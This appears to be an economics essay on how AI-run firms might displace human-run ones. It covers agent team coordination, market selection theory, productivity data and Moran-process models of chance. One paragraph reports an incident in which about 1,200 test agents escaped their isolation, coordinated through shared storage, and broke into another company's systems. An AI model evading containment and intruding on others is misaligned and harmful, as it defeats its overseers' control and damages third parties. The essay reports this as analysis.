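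Whether AI displaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether firms do better by combining the two. If the skills of people and AI are complementary, some mixture produces the most for its cost, and the best mixture shifts gradually as AI improves. If mixing makes a firm worse than either pure type, people work in human-only firms, which lose all their business once AI-only firms become cheaper. An economy can move from the first case to the second, so years of slow job losses could end in a sudden collapse in human employment.

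Change inside a firm can be abrupt. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after an allowance for risk. If a person costs 100 plus 5 for the risk of error, and an AI system costs 60 plus 50 for legal and reputational risk, the person keeps the whole task, at 105 against 110. If the AI's risk cost then falls to 40, its total falls to 100 and it takes over the whole task. An organisation with many tasks could still convert gradually, one task at a time, because costs and risks differ between tasks.

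### How well AI agents coordinate today

A coordination value above 1 would mean that doubling an already large team more than doubles its output, but current AI teams are well below that. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis, using ten times as many agents achieves about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). Imas and colleagues cite Ord's results as a scaling exponent of 0.48 to 0.68, which corresponds to c in the output formula. With those values, the best firm would have two to five copies.

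This comparison ignores time. Agents in a team work in parallel. In one of Ord's examples, four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent but could in theory finish in half the time. The estimate therefore probably understates what AI teams are worth to a customer in a hurry, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge.

They also cite two studies from 2025. Cemri and colleagues found that teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing work over or didn't check it properly. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on plans whose steps must be done in order. The Decoder describes another comparison, in which a single agent almost always matched or beat teams with the same computing budget. All three tested models that are now at least a year old.

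Newer work suggests that AI agents can learn to coordinate. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation in which a CEO agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents use a shared message board and get the same reward, based on what the organisation achieves. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation and 23.8% as a single agent. Two other models without this training did worse as organisations than as single agents on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

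Most of the trained organisation's advantage came from using more computing. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent use as many tokens as the organisation, it closed about four-fifths of the gap but took around three times as long. Organising the agents therefore saved a lot of time and perhaps a little money.

Several experiments have looked for the best team size. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divides 100 agents into equal teams and gets better results from medium-sized teams than from 100 separate agents or one big team. In *AgentFugue* (2026), the quality of each agent's work levels off at about five identical copies. These results fit a model in which coordination is below 1 and firms have a best size.

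The best size also depends on the work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), adding planners helps up to sixteen, the largest number tested, while adding programmers and checkers stops helping after four. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares AI teams with Amdahl's law, a computing rule for how much parallel work can speed up a task. If half of a task must be done in sequence, adding workers can at most double the speed. AI teams generally gained most on tasks with little sequential work, as the law predicts. The model's single coordination score hides this variation. AI firms could cross the threshold in an industry where work divides easily and remain far below it elsewhere.

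Very large teams of AI agents can still make progress. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce the program pandoc. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9% and 1,024 reached 55.1%. The last step used eight times as many agents to gain about four percentage points. The remaining tests may have been harder, so the scores are an imperfect measure of output, but few customers would pay eight times as much for that improvement.

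An incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. According to Imas and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing were supposed to be isolated, but they found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how their work would be graded, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents didn't do their assigned tasks, while Clark cites the break-in as evidence that agents can achieve more together than separately. They can both be right, because the agents organised themselves effectively in pursuit of something nobody had asked for. That would be a serious problem for the owner of an AI-run firm.

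Opinions differ on how fast coordination will improve. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, writes that he had expected people would, for some time, have to design how AI teams are organised, but now thinks AI can learn to do it. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to better individual agents.

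There is less data on real firms. Imas and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and Koning that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups. This seems similar to the model's result that adding AI copies that coordinate poorly makes the best firm smaller, but the two measure size differently. In the model, a firm that is half specialists (0.75) and half AI copies with a coordination of 0.5 has an average of 0.625 and a best size of 3.7, down from 6. That size includes AI copies, while the 25% refers only to people. A start-up with 15 employees and 200 AI agents would count as small in Kim and Koning's data and large in the model.

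### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes perfect competition, so no firm makes a profit, not even a giant AI firm that supplies a whole market. If it charged more than its costs, a newcomer could undercut and replace it. If nobody could challenge the giant and its costs were near zero, its most profitable price in the large market would be 0.15, half the most any buyer would pay. At that price, a member of a balanced human team would bring in 2.07, eight times the original outside wage. The giant's high price could therefore let human firms survive, unless it cut the price to drive them out. Imas and colleagues expect that regulation, capacity limits, supply contracts and competition among AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over in practice.

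The model also assumes that all AI copies are identical, which favours people because human teams win by combining different strengths. If a developer offered separate AI coders and writers with the same task skills as the people, and a coordination of 0.78, a balanced AI team would produce 14.7 units per copy, slightly more than the human team's 13.8. Mixed AI teams already exist. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, a strong model led sixteen cheaper ones and came within 1.4 points of a team made up only of copies of the strong model, at 70% lower cost.

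The model also holds the price of computing fixed, however many copies firms run. Small changes in this price can matter as much as better AI. At the start of the sudden path, an 11% fall would make AI-only firms as cheap as human-only ones even if the AI did not improve, though some people might keep jobs in mixed firms. A 20% rise, perhaps because expanding AI firms bought up the available chips, would delay the crossover until AI coordination reached about 0.92.

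The model also leaves out law and customer loyalty. If customers would pay 10% more for the work of a human firm, the crossover would move from a coordination of 0.85 to about 0.89. That would delay the loss of human firms but not prevent it, as long as AI kept improving. A law requiring a person in certain jobs could prevent it in the industries the law covered. Banerjee and colleagues offer a way to include weaker rules, by adding the expected cost of legal trouble to the price of using AI.

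Finally, the model has no timescale, so the "sudden" loss of human-only firms is sudden only with respect to AI capability.

### Could AI make firms smaller?

Coase argued that a firm keeps work in-house when organising it there costs less than buying it on the market. The cost of buying includes finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract. Imas and colleagues study AI that makes it cheaper to organise work inside a firm, which favours large firms. They contrast this with *The Coasean Singularity?*, in which Shahidi and colleagues consider whether AI agents could remove the costs of searching and contracting in markets. If they did, firms could buy much more of what they need, and many might shrink.

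Human-run firms would then find it easier to compete. A small firm with good judgement about its customers could buy everything else, including AI labour, on the same terms as a large one. But if its AI agents chose the suppliers and agreed the prices, the firm would be mixed or AI-run, even if it had only one owner and no other staff.

AI could also shrink human teams because each person produces more with it, leaving colleagues with more of that person's work to fit together with their own. In an example from *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the fastest team for a large job falls from 100 people without AI to about 18 with agents ten times as capable. These team sizes exclude AI copies, and the people might direct thousands of them.

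Whether firms grow or shrink depends partly on whether AI agents work better with copies of themselves than with other companies' agents. Copies inside one firm can share everything they know. Agents from different firms have reasons to bargain and hide information, as their owners do. Most experiments so far have used agents with a common goal, so they provide little evidence about dealings between firms. Company accounts could eventually help settle the question. If AI mainly improves coordination inside firms, sales should become concentrated in fewer of them. If it mainly makes markets cheaper to use, firms should spend a growing share of their budgets on buying from one another.

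## How strongly do markets select between firms?

A firm that can undersell its rivals doesn't displace them until customers switch, and the model by Imas and colleagues leaves out how long that takes. Data on real firms suggest that selection between them is usually slow, and that firms change more from within than by taking business from one another. By contrast, some economists have treated competition as a form of natural selection that the best-run firms reliably survive.

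### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict which firms will prevail without assuming that the people running them have much foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller changes course. Similarly, the firms in an industry can become better suited to their conditions because some firms replace others, even if no individual firm changes. However, Alchian also expected firms to imitate successful rivals.

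In his account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one, and to do that it only has to be better than its actual competitors. AI-run firms could therefore gain market share while making many mistakes, as long as human-run firms made costlier ones.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953. In a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, he argued that a business will prosper and expand if it acts as profit maximisation would require, even if it does so by habit or chance. He said a business that acts otherwise will lose resources and can survive only with outside money. He concluded that economists may assume firms maximise profit, whatever their managers are thinking. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls Alchian's version much milder because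 it promises only that relatively better firms will win.

### How an advantage turns into a share

Let A be the total output of AI-run firms and H the total output of human-run firms, and suppose they grow at steady rates a and h. The selection coefficient s is a − h. If p is the AI-run share, the ratio A/H equals p/(1 − p), which is the odds that a random unit of output comes from an AI-run firm. This ratio grows at the rate s, so its logarithm rises by s each year:

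ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + st

Here p₀ is the share at the start and t is the number of years. The left side changes at a rate of (dp/dt)/(p(1 − p)). Setting that equal to s gives the replicator equation for two forms:

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p)

The log-odds are about −4.6 at a share of 1% and zero at 50%, so going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/s years.

| s per year | Years from one in a million to 1% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 50% to 99% |
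| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 461 | 230 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

An s of 1 is extreme, since the ratio of AI-run to human-run output would nearly triple every year. AI-run firms are so rare today that even with an s of 0.2 they could need decades to reach 1% of output by growth alone.

AI-run firms gain market share much faster if human-run firms also convert to being AI-run. In the earlier example, AI-run firms grew by 20% a year and human-run firms by 5%, which adds ln(1.2/1.05), or 0.134, to the log-odds of the AI-run share each year. Starting from a 1% share, AI-run firms would take 34 years to reach half of the market through growth alone. If 4% of human-run firms also converted each year, it would take less than ten years.

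These timings assume that s stays constant, which is unlikely if part of the advantage is novelty.

### When the better firm doesn't win

Sidney Winter replied to Friedman in 1964 by trying to identify the circumstances in which competition would select profit maximisers, as Hodgson (1994) recounts in *Optimisation and Evolution*. For that to happen, a profitable firm must at least expand, which a family happy with one restaurant won't do. It must also keep behaving in the way that made it profitable, unlike a shop that hits on the right prices by luck and sets different ones the next year.

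Winter and Richard Nelson later built an evolutionary theory of the economy that does not assume that firms maximise profit. In their 1982 book, firms follow routines, expand out of their profits when the routines work, and search for better ones when they don't. Selection between firms therefore happens at the same time as change within them. Nelson and Winter also saw a difficulty for Friedman, which Blume and Easley quote: the ranking of decision rules by profit may depend on market conditions, and those conditions change as the winners grow. Suppose AI-run shops did well by finding suppliers' unsold stock and buying it cheaply. Once half of all shops were doing that, unsold stock would be scarce and expensive.

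Blume and Easley test the survival argument in a model economy where owners can invest only in their own firms and nobody can borrow. Profit maximisers drive out equally patient rivals if their returns are consistently higher. But survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's patience. Suppose one firm earns 12% a year and its owner reinvests 94% of the proceeds, while another earns 10% and its owner reinvests 97%. The first grows by 5.3% a year and the second by 6.7%, so the less profitable firm gradually takes over. AI-run firms could shrink relative to their rivals in this way if their owners withdrew the gains.

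Even when only maximisers survive, the economy may not settle down. Changes in output move prices, and new prices change which firms are most profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, the economy cycles forever. The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued much earlier that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should assume selection rather than maximising, because selection produces maximising only in certain circumstances.

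Investors won't necessarily solve the problem by moving money to the best firms. In Blume and Easley's model, they do this if they all have correct expectations, but then unprofitable firms never start, so the market has none to eliminate. When investors disagree, those who are wrong can keep an unprofitable firm alive for good, and in some of the examples they grow richer. An enthusiastic backer could sustain a loss-making AI-run firm for years, just as a loyal one could sustain a human-run firm that AI had made obsolete.

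### Wide gaps between competitors

Manufacturing plants in the same industry differ widely in productivity. If competition quickly removed inefficient firms, those left would be about equally productive. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), Syverson ranked the plants in each narrowly defined US manufacturing industry by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. In China and India, researchers found ratios above five to one.

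Part of the gap comes from management. Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen, whose work Syverson cites, scored firms on everyday management practices. They found that poor management is more common where competition is weak, and in family firms that hand control to the eldest son. A badly run human firm in a sheltered market might survive an AI-run rival for the same reasons it has survived better-run human ones.

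More productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied, so selection does occur. But a plant's advantage fades. Syverson reports that plants typically keep 60% to 80% of it from one year to the next, so half is gone within about one to three years. Suppose being AI-run gave firms an s of 0.2 in the first year, and s then fell each year to 70% of its previous value. The total gain in log-odds would be 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or 0.67, which would only raise their share from 1% to about 2%. To displace human-run firms, AI-run firms would have to renew their lead, perhaps by adopting better models before their rivals did.

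Inefficient firms survive partly because buyers cannot always easily substitute one producer's goods for another's (Syverson, 2004). A plant with lower costs can undercut its rivals and take their customers, but a lower price wins fewer of them when each producer offers something a little different or is closer to some buyers. AI-run firms should therefore spread faster in selling phone chargers than in running village pubs, even with the same cost advantage in both.

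A firm's survival also depends on demand for its products, not just on its efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could see prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so measures based on revenue understate their efficiency. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves and sells them at $1 each, while another uses the same inputs to make 100 loaves and sells them at $1.30 each. The first is more efficient, but the second takes in more money, $130 against $120. Foster and colleagues found that earlier studies, by relying on revenue, had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival. An AI-run firm could therefore be more efficient than a human-run competitor and still close first if demand for its products were weaker.

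### How much business moves between firms

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, measured selection among about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. They split each industry's productivity growth into two parts:

change in industry productivity = Σ(m̄ᵢ × Δπᵢ) + Σ(Δmᵢ × π̄ᵢ)

For firm i, m is its share of the industry's workers and π is its output per worker. A bar marks the average of two successive years, and Δ marks the change between them. The first sum measures improvement within firms, and the second measures the effect of workers moving between firms. The split resembles the Price equation, where the second sum corresponds to the selection term.

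In a hypothetical industry, two firms each employ half the workers, one producing 100 units per worker and the other 200. Both firms then raise output per worker by 2%, and 1% of the industry's workers move from the weaker firm to the stronger. Average output per worker rises from 150 to 154.02 units. Improvement within the firms contributes 3.01 units of the increase, and the movement of workers contributes the other 1.01, about a quarter.

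In real industries the proportion was much lower. In the median industry, the movement of workers between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US and 6% in the UK. In Germany the figure was −1%, so on balance workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. Individual industries varied without much pattern. In textiles, for example, the figure was 57% in France and negative in the other three countries.

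These figures probably understate selection. Dosi and colleagues couldn't identify openings and closures in their data, which also excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees. Syverson, drawing on US research that includes openings and closures, describes reallocation's contribution as substantial. A measure based on employment shares would also barely register the change if a firm run by software took half of an industry's customers with hardly any staff.

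Dosi and colleagues therefore also looked at sales. Productivity explained only 14% to 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth, depending on the country, which was less than lasting differences between firms unrelated to productivity explained. A firm whose productivity was 1% higher this year typically had sales growth about 0.2 percentage points higher, but 1% higher productivity last year lowered growth by about the same amount. These effects roughly cancel when a firm's productivity lead is steady, so sales grew faster mainly at firms whose lead was increasing, and an existing lead added almost nothing.

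If this pattern held for AI-run firms, they would replace human-run firms slowly. If their productivity rose 20% a year faster than that of human-run firms, s would be 0.2 × ln(1.2), or about 0.036, and they would take about 126 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. If their relative productivity doubled every year, they would take about 33 years. These estimates extrapolate a relationship among ordinary manufacturers far beyond the data, and a firm with a tiny fraction of its rivals' costs might behave quite differently. They still give a rough idea of how large an advantage AI-run firms would need for ordinary market forces to act quickly.

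The link is weak partly because efficient firms may take their advantage as profit. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) finds that among industrial firms in Italy and France, differences in efficiency lead mainly to lasting differences in profitability and have little effect on growth. An owner who replaced managers with AI and left prices unchanged would earn more without taking customers from other firms.

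The link between firms' productivity and their growth also seems to have weakened in the US. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that productivity differences between firms have widened since 2000, but employment has become less responsive to them. Among young high-tech firms, the response fell to between half and two-thirds of its 1990s peak. Decker and colleagues attribute the change to greater frictions, which make it costly for firms to adjust their workforce.

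Those frictions may be the best reason to doubt that the historical record applies to AI. A restaurant chain that wants to double in size has to recruit and train managers for the new branches, whereas an AI-run firm could run more copies of the same software. If hiring and training are what hold productive firms back, AI-run firms would turn a given advantage into growth much faster than past firms did. They would not if the limit is finding customers, as it was for most of the AI-run businesses in the recent trials.

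### The rise of chain stores

American retailing is a rare case of one form of organisation visibly gaining on another. According to Decker and colleagues, single-shop firms' share of US retail sales and employment fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Large national chains accounted for nearly all of the change, and their shops were about 35% more productive and far less likely to close.

The ratio of other retailers to single-shop firms rose from 1 to 2 in thirty years. That gives an s of ln(2)/30, or 0.023 per year, and at that rate going from 1% to 50% of a market takes about 200 years. An s close to the lowest in the table above can therefore correspond to a change that most shoppers would have noticed and many shopkeepers would have found brutal.

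The figure is rough. Part of the shift came from single-shop firms that changed category by opening a second branch. The figure also averages the national chains with smaller ones that grew less, so the national chains' advantage must have been larger. The national chains had to find sites and build on them, which an online business doesn't have to do.

### Faster selection among investors

Selection can be much quicker where competitors repeatedly bet against one another. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley study traders who buy securities that pay out if a particular event happens. Suppose two traders save the same fraction of their wealth and split it between a security that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't, in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The true probability of the event is 60%, but one trader believes it is 60% and the other believes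 it is 50%.

The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, each time the event happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, each time it doesn't. The logarithm of this ratio therefore rises by an average of 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or 0.020, per round. This has the same form as the equation for firms, so the accurate trader needs about 230 rounds to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half. A fund that trades daily would take less than a year, but a company deciding where to build factories may place a comparable bet only once in several years.

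Saving matters here as well. If the accurate trader saved 95% of her wealth each round and the less accurate trader saved 97%, the difference in saving would be worth 0.021 a round. That is slightly more than the difference in accuracy, so the less accurate trader would eventually own almost all the wealth.

Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extends the result to traders who learn from experience. If traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible outcome, wealth goes to those whose beliefs approach the truth. Among these successful learners, the market favours those who had less to learn. The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Coury later showed that traders with a range of beliefs can then survive, including some whose beliefs never approach the truth.

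AI systems that forecast well would have the clearest advantage in trading, where bets are frequent and settle quickly. Most business decisions are less like this. There is no market for betting on whether a particular street is a good place for a café, so a café owner's poor judgement costs less than a trader's and takes longer to show.

### New forms in new firms

Organisational ecologists have a different reason to expect slow adjustment. Hannan and Freeman argued that customers, lenders and staff prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability depends on fixed procedures and settled lines of authority, which also make an organisation hard to change. A firm that replaces them temporarily loses the reliability that had protected it. Competition therefore favours rigid firms, and this rigidity led Hannan and Freeman to expect new organisational forms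 mostly in new firms.

*Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a similar problem for firms facing AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. It treats a firm as a network of production steps. Speeding up a step in the middle helps little if the later steps can't keep up, so an established firm would probably find its easiest gains at the end of the process. To gain more, it would have to build new paths through the network, which takes skilled people away from the work that earns money now. A new firm can design its process around AI from the start.

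Two things could weaken this advantage for new firms. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI agents might build up the knowledge needed to coordinate a reorganised firm much faster than people have. They also expect that a lone founder with a staff of AI agents would soon face competitors using the same cheap AI. The new firm would then keep its lead only while its design was hard to copy.

If no existing firm converts to being AI-run, AI-run start-ups can replace human-run firms only so fast. Suppose one firm in ten closes each year and an AI-run start-up takes the place of each. Half of all firms would be AI-run after about seven years. But start-ups are usually small. If each year's new firms took over only 2% of total output, AI-run firms would take 34 years to reach half of it. Many would also fail, since about half of new firms close within five years, according to research that Dosi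 and colleagues cite. For output to shift faster, AI-run start-ups would have to outgrow the firms around them.

Ecologists also found that the prospects of a form depend on how many organisations already have it. The first few struggle because banks and customers are unfamiliar with them. Each additional one makes the form more familiar, but once there are many, they mainly compete with one another. The AI agents in recent trials faced the early problem of unfamiliarity when websites treated them as bots. Their s might therefore be negative while they are rare and positive later.

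*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations of this process by Carroll and Harrison. The populations took a very long time to settle, and weaker forms often survived if they had become established early. It also describes Barnett's finding that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, because their size and standing protect them from failure. Nearly all large organisations today are human-run, so they would benefit from that protection even if they were inefficient.

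### Replacement and conversion so far

Most known AI-run businesses, such as Andon Labs' shop and café, were AI-run from the start, so they count towards replacement. But they are too few to have taken a measurable share of any market. Established firms have mainly changed by having AI do more of the tasks, such as making charts at Epoch AI, which is at best a step towards conversion.

To compare AI-run and human-run firms properly, researchers would need separate growth, entry and exit rates for each group and for mixed firms. The productivity studies described here don't sort firms by who makes the decisions. Kim and Koning find that AI start-ups employ fewer people, but a firm can do that without growing faster or being more likely to survive than its rivals.

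We can still estimate which process will matter more at first. Conversion adds more to the AI-run share than selection does as long as that share is below about c/s, where c is the fraction of human-run firms that converts each year. Suppose 1,000 of ten million equally sized firms were AI-run, a share of 0.01%. Even with s at 1, selection would add only 0.01 percentage points in a year, and conversion would add as much if one human-run firm in 10,000 handed its decisions to AI.

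Conversion is therefore likely to be the larger force at first, unless almost no established firm is willing to try it. If firms converted more slowly, replacement would overtake conversion at a lower market share, but that share could take far longer to reach.

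## When does chance decide which kind of organisation survives?

The equations for market selection describe the AI-run share as a smooth curve, which works when thousands of firms of each type compete, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. But AI-run organisations are still so rare that a few closures could remove them from an industry even if they had lower costs. Luck could also help them spread even if they had no advantage. A simple model from biology gives the probability of each outcome.

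### One newcomer among a hundred

The statistician Patrick Moran published the model in 1958. Applied to an industry, it starts with N equally large firms, one AI-run and the rest human-run. At each step, a founder opens a copy of an existing firm, and a firm picked at random closes to make room for it. Founders are r times as likely to copy any given AI-run firm as any given human-run one. This r is called relative fitness, and r = 1.1 means a 10% advantage. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) explains that the process always ends in fixation, when one type makes up the whole population.

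The number of AI-run firms behaves like a gambler's winnings. Whenever it changes, it goes up or down by one, and a rise is r times as likely as a fall. Let xᵢ be the chance of fixation when there are i AI-run firms. It is the average of the chances one step up and one step down, weighted r to 1:

xᵢ = (r × xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁)/(r + 1)

Rearranging this gives xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)/r. Each extra AI-run firm therefore adds 1/r times as much to the chance as the one before it. The first firm adds x₁, and all N additions must sum to 1, because fixation is certain once every firm is AI-run:

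x₁ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1

The bracket is a geometric series, so a single newcomer takes over with probability

x₁ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N)

If neither form has an advantage, every term in the bracket is 1 and the chance is 1/N, the value that *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) gives for pure drift. The same steps give the chance for any starting number. In an industry of 100 firms, AI-run firms take over with these probabilities:

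| AI-run firms' advantage | Starting with 1 | Starting with 10 | Starting with 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% worse | 0.6% | 6% | 38% |
| None | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% better | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| 10% better | 9.1% | 61% | 99% |

Chance matters most while a form of organisation is rare. A form that is 10% better still dies out ten times in eleven if it starts with a single firm. If it starts with ten firms, it is more likely than not to win, and with fifty it is almost certain to.

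Adding competitors makes a firm with no advantage less likely to take over by luck, but hardly changes the chance for a firm with an advantage. In a very large population, the chance for a newcomer with an advantage approaches 1 − 1/r. A firm with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1) has a 9.1% chance of taking over whether there are a hundred firms or a million, while the chance for a firm with no advantage falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

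Drift is also slow. When a newcomer with no advantage takes over an industry of 100 firms, the takeover lasts 99 firm lifetimes on average, or about a thousand years if firms last ten years. AI-run firms are therefore very unlikely to take over a large industry through drift. Drift could much more easily eliminate the first AI-run firms, or determine whether AI-run or human-run firms end up with all four garages in a small town. With four garages, a newcomer with no advantage has a 25% chance of taking over, and a takeover lasts only about three firm lifetimes.

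### How large an advantage outweighs luck

The selection coefficient s is r − 1 in this model. When s is small, r^N is close to e^(Ns), and the newcomer's chance is about s/(1 − e^(−Ns)). Dividing by 1/N, the chance under drift alone, shows how much the advantage improves on luck:

N × s/(1 − e^(−Ns))

This ratio is 1.05 when N × s is 0.1, 1.6 when it is 1, and 10 when it is 10. As a rule of thumb, selection decides the outcome when N × s is well above 1, and drift decides it when the value is well below 1. A 1% advantage among 100 firms is borderline, because N × s is 1.

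Here s is the advantage per generation, and a generation is the average lifetime of a firm. If firms last ten years, an advantage of 0.02 a year is about 0.2 per generation, so N × s is 20 in an industry of 100 firms. An advantage that would take centuries to spread through a market can therefore still be far stronger than drift.

The rule is less reassuring in concentrated markets, because N counts firms of equal size. Suppose one firm makes half of an industry's sales and 500 small firms share the rest. The effective number of firms, commonly measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, is then about four. A good or bad year at the large firm would outweigh any difference between AI-run and human-run firms among the other 500.

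The Moran model also assumes that every firm competes with every other, while real firms mostly compete with their neighbours. This doesn't change the average chance that a form with no advantage will spread from one firm to all of them. *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (2011) gives a short proof in which each of the N firms starts with its own colour. One colour must eventually take over, so the colours' chances add up to 1 and average 1/N, whatever the network. But some networks raise the chances of a form that has an advantage.

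### Repeated attempts

A single AI-run firm may well fail, but founders can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability x and starts after the previous one has died out, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − x)^k. With a 10% advantage in an industry of 100 firms, eight attempts make a takeover more likely than not, and fifty make it 99% likely. Repeated attempts can also let a form with no advantage take over. The chance of this passes 50% after 69 attempts, or after 119 if the form is 1% worse.

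Human-run firms can also come back, so a takeover may not be permanent. Suppose newcomers of both kinds arrive equally often, but so rarely that one takeover attempt ends before the next begins. In the long run, the industry is entirely AI-run for r^(N−1) times as long as it is entirely human-run. With 100 firms, this ratio is 1 if neither kind has an advantage, 2.7 if AI-run firms are 1% better and about 12,500 if they are 10% better. Repeated entry on both sides therefore makes luck less important, though only over a very long time.

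Entry rates also matter. If founders started ten AI-run firms for every human-run one, the industry would spend ten times as long under AI-run firms as under human-run ones, even if the AI-run firms were no better. This could easily happen because AI-run firms are cheap to start.

### Firms that share an AI model

These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but AI-run firms may all use the same few models. In Andon Labs' trial, GPT-6.2 Astra turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too literally, and it is likely to make the same mistake in its next business. The failures of its five businesses are therefore much weaker evidence than the failures of five unrelated founders would be.

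Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the luck of any two firms in a group, so that ρ is 0 if their fortunes are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. A group of n firms then provides as much information as this many independent firms:

n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent firms among 100 is 100 if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, about nine if ρ is 0.1 and two if ρ is 0.5. In the last two cases, adding more firms barely raises the number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. The correlation for real AI-run firms is unknown, and would depend on how much their models, instructions and markets had in common.

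Suppose AI-run firms grow on average 15 percentage points a year faster than human-run ones, and luck typically moves a firm's annual growth by 30 points. With 100 independent firms of each type, the gap between the two groups' average growth would reach twice the typical effect of luck on that gap after about four months. If luck were correlated among the AI-run firms, with ρ = 0.5, this would take about eight years. With one firm of each type, it would take 32 years.

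Which kind of firm survives also depends on whether disasters hit firms of the same kind together. Suppose an AI-run firm has a 95% chance each year of growing by 20% and a 5% chance of losing 95% of its business, while human-run firms grow steadily by 5%. If disasters strike AI-run firms separately, the group grows by about 14% a year and displaces the human-run firms. If every disaster strikes all of them at once, one bad year cancels the growth of more than sixteen good ones. Although the AI-run firms still do better in 19 years out of 20, their long-run growth falls to 2.4% a year, and the human-run firms displace them.

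*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) describes an extreme version. Passengers must choose between two ferries, one sound and one leaking. Rational passengers all board the sound one, while irrational passengers board either. If the sound ferry happens to sink, every rational passenger drowns, but some irrational ones survive on the other boat.

In Kuhle's model, entrepreneurs choose technology A or B in each period. A is the better choice with probability P, above one half, and everyone who chose wrongly goes out of business. Rational entrepreneurs always choose A, so they survive or fail together, and their probability of surviving t periods is P^t. If P is 0.95, that is 36% after 20 periods and under 1% after 100. Entrepreneurs who choose at random do worse individually, but some of them are right every time, so their type survives.

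This result depends on an unlimited supply of entrepreneurs. If 1,000 firms chose A or B by tossing a coin and nobody replaced the failures, about half would close in each period and roughly one would be left after ten. There would be a 60% chance that all the rational firms were still in business. In a real market, the less reliable type can outlast the better one only if its survivors can replace the firms that fail, as new human-run firms usually could.

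Kuhle's argument about incentives applies more directly to AI. Each firm wants the best model available, and none gains by choosing a worse one to make the group more varied. A security flaw in the most popular model, or its developer's decision to withdraw it, could close thousands of AI-run firms that were outcompeting human-run rivals. Unlike Kuhle's entrepreneurs, these firms could start again with another model. A shared failure would therefore probably delay displacement rather than prevent it, unless customers or lawmakers refused to give AI-run firms a second chance.

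### Luck in the growth of ordinary firms

Chance may explain much of what happens to ordinary firms. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (Denrell, Fang and Liu, 2015) collects models in which all firms are equally able, yet some grow large, stay profitable or survive for decades.

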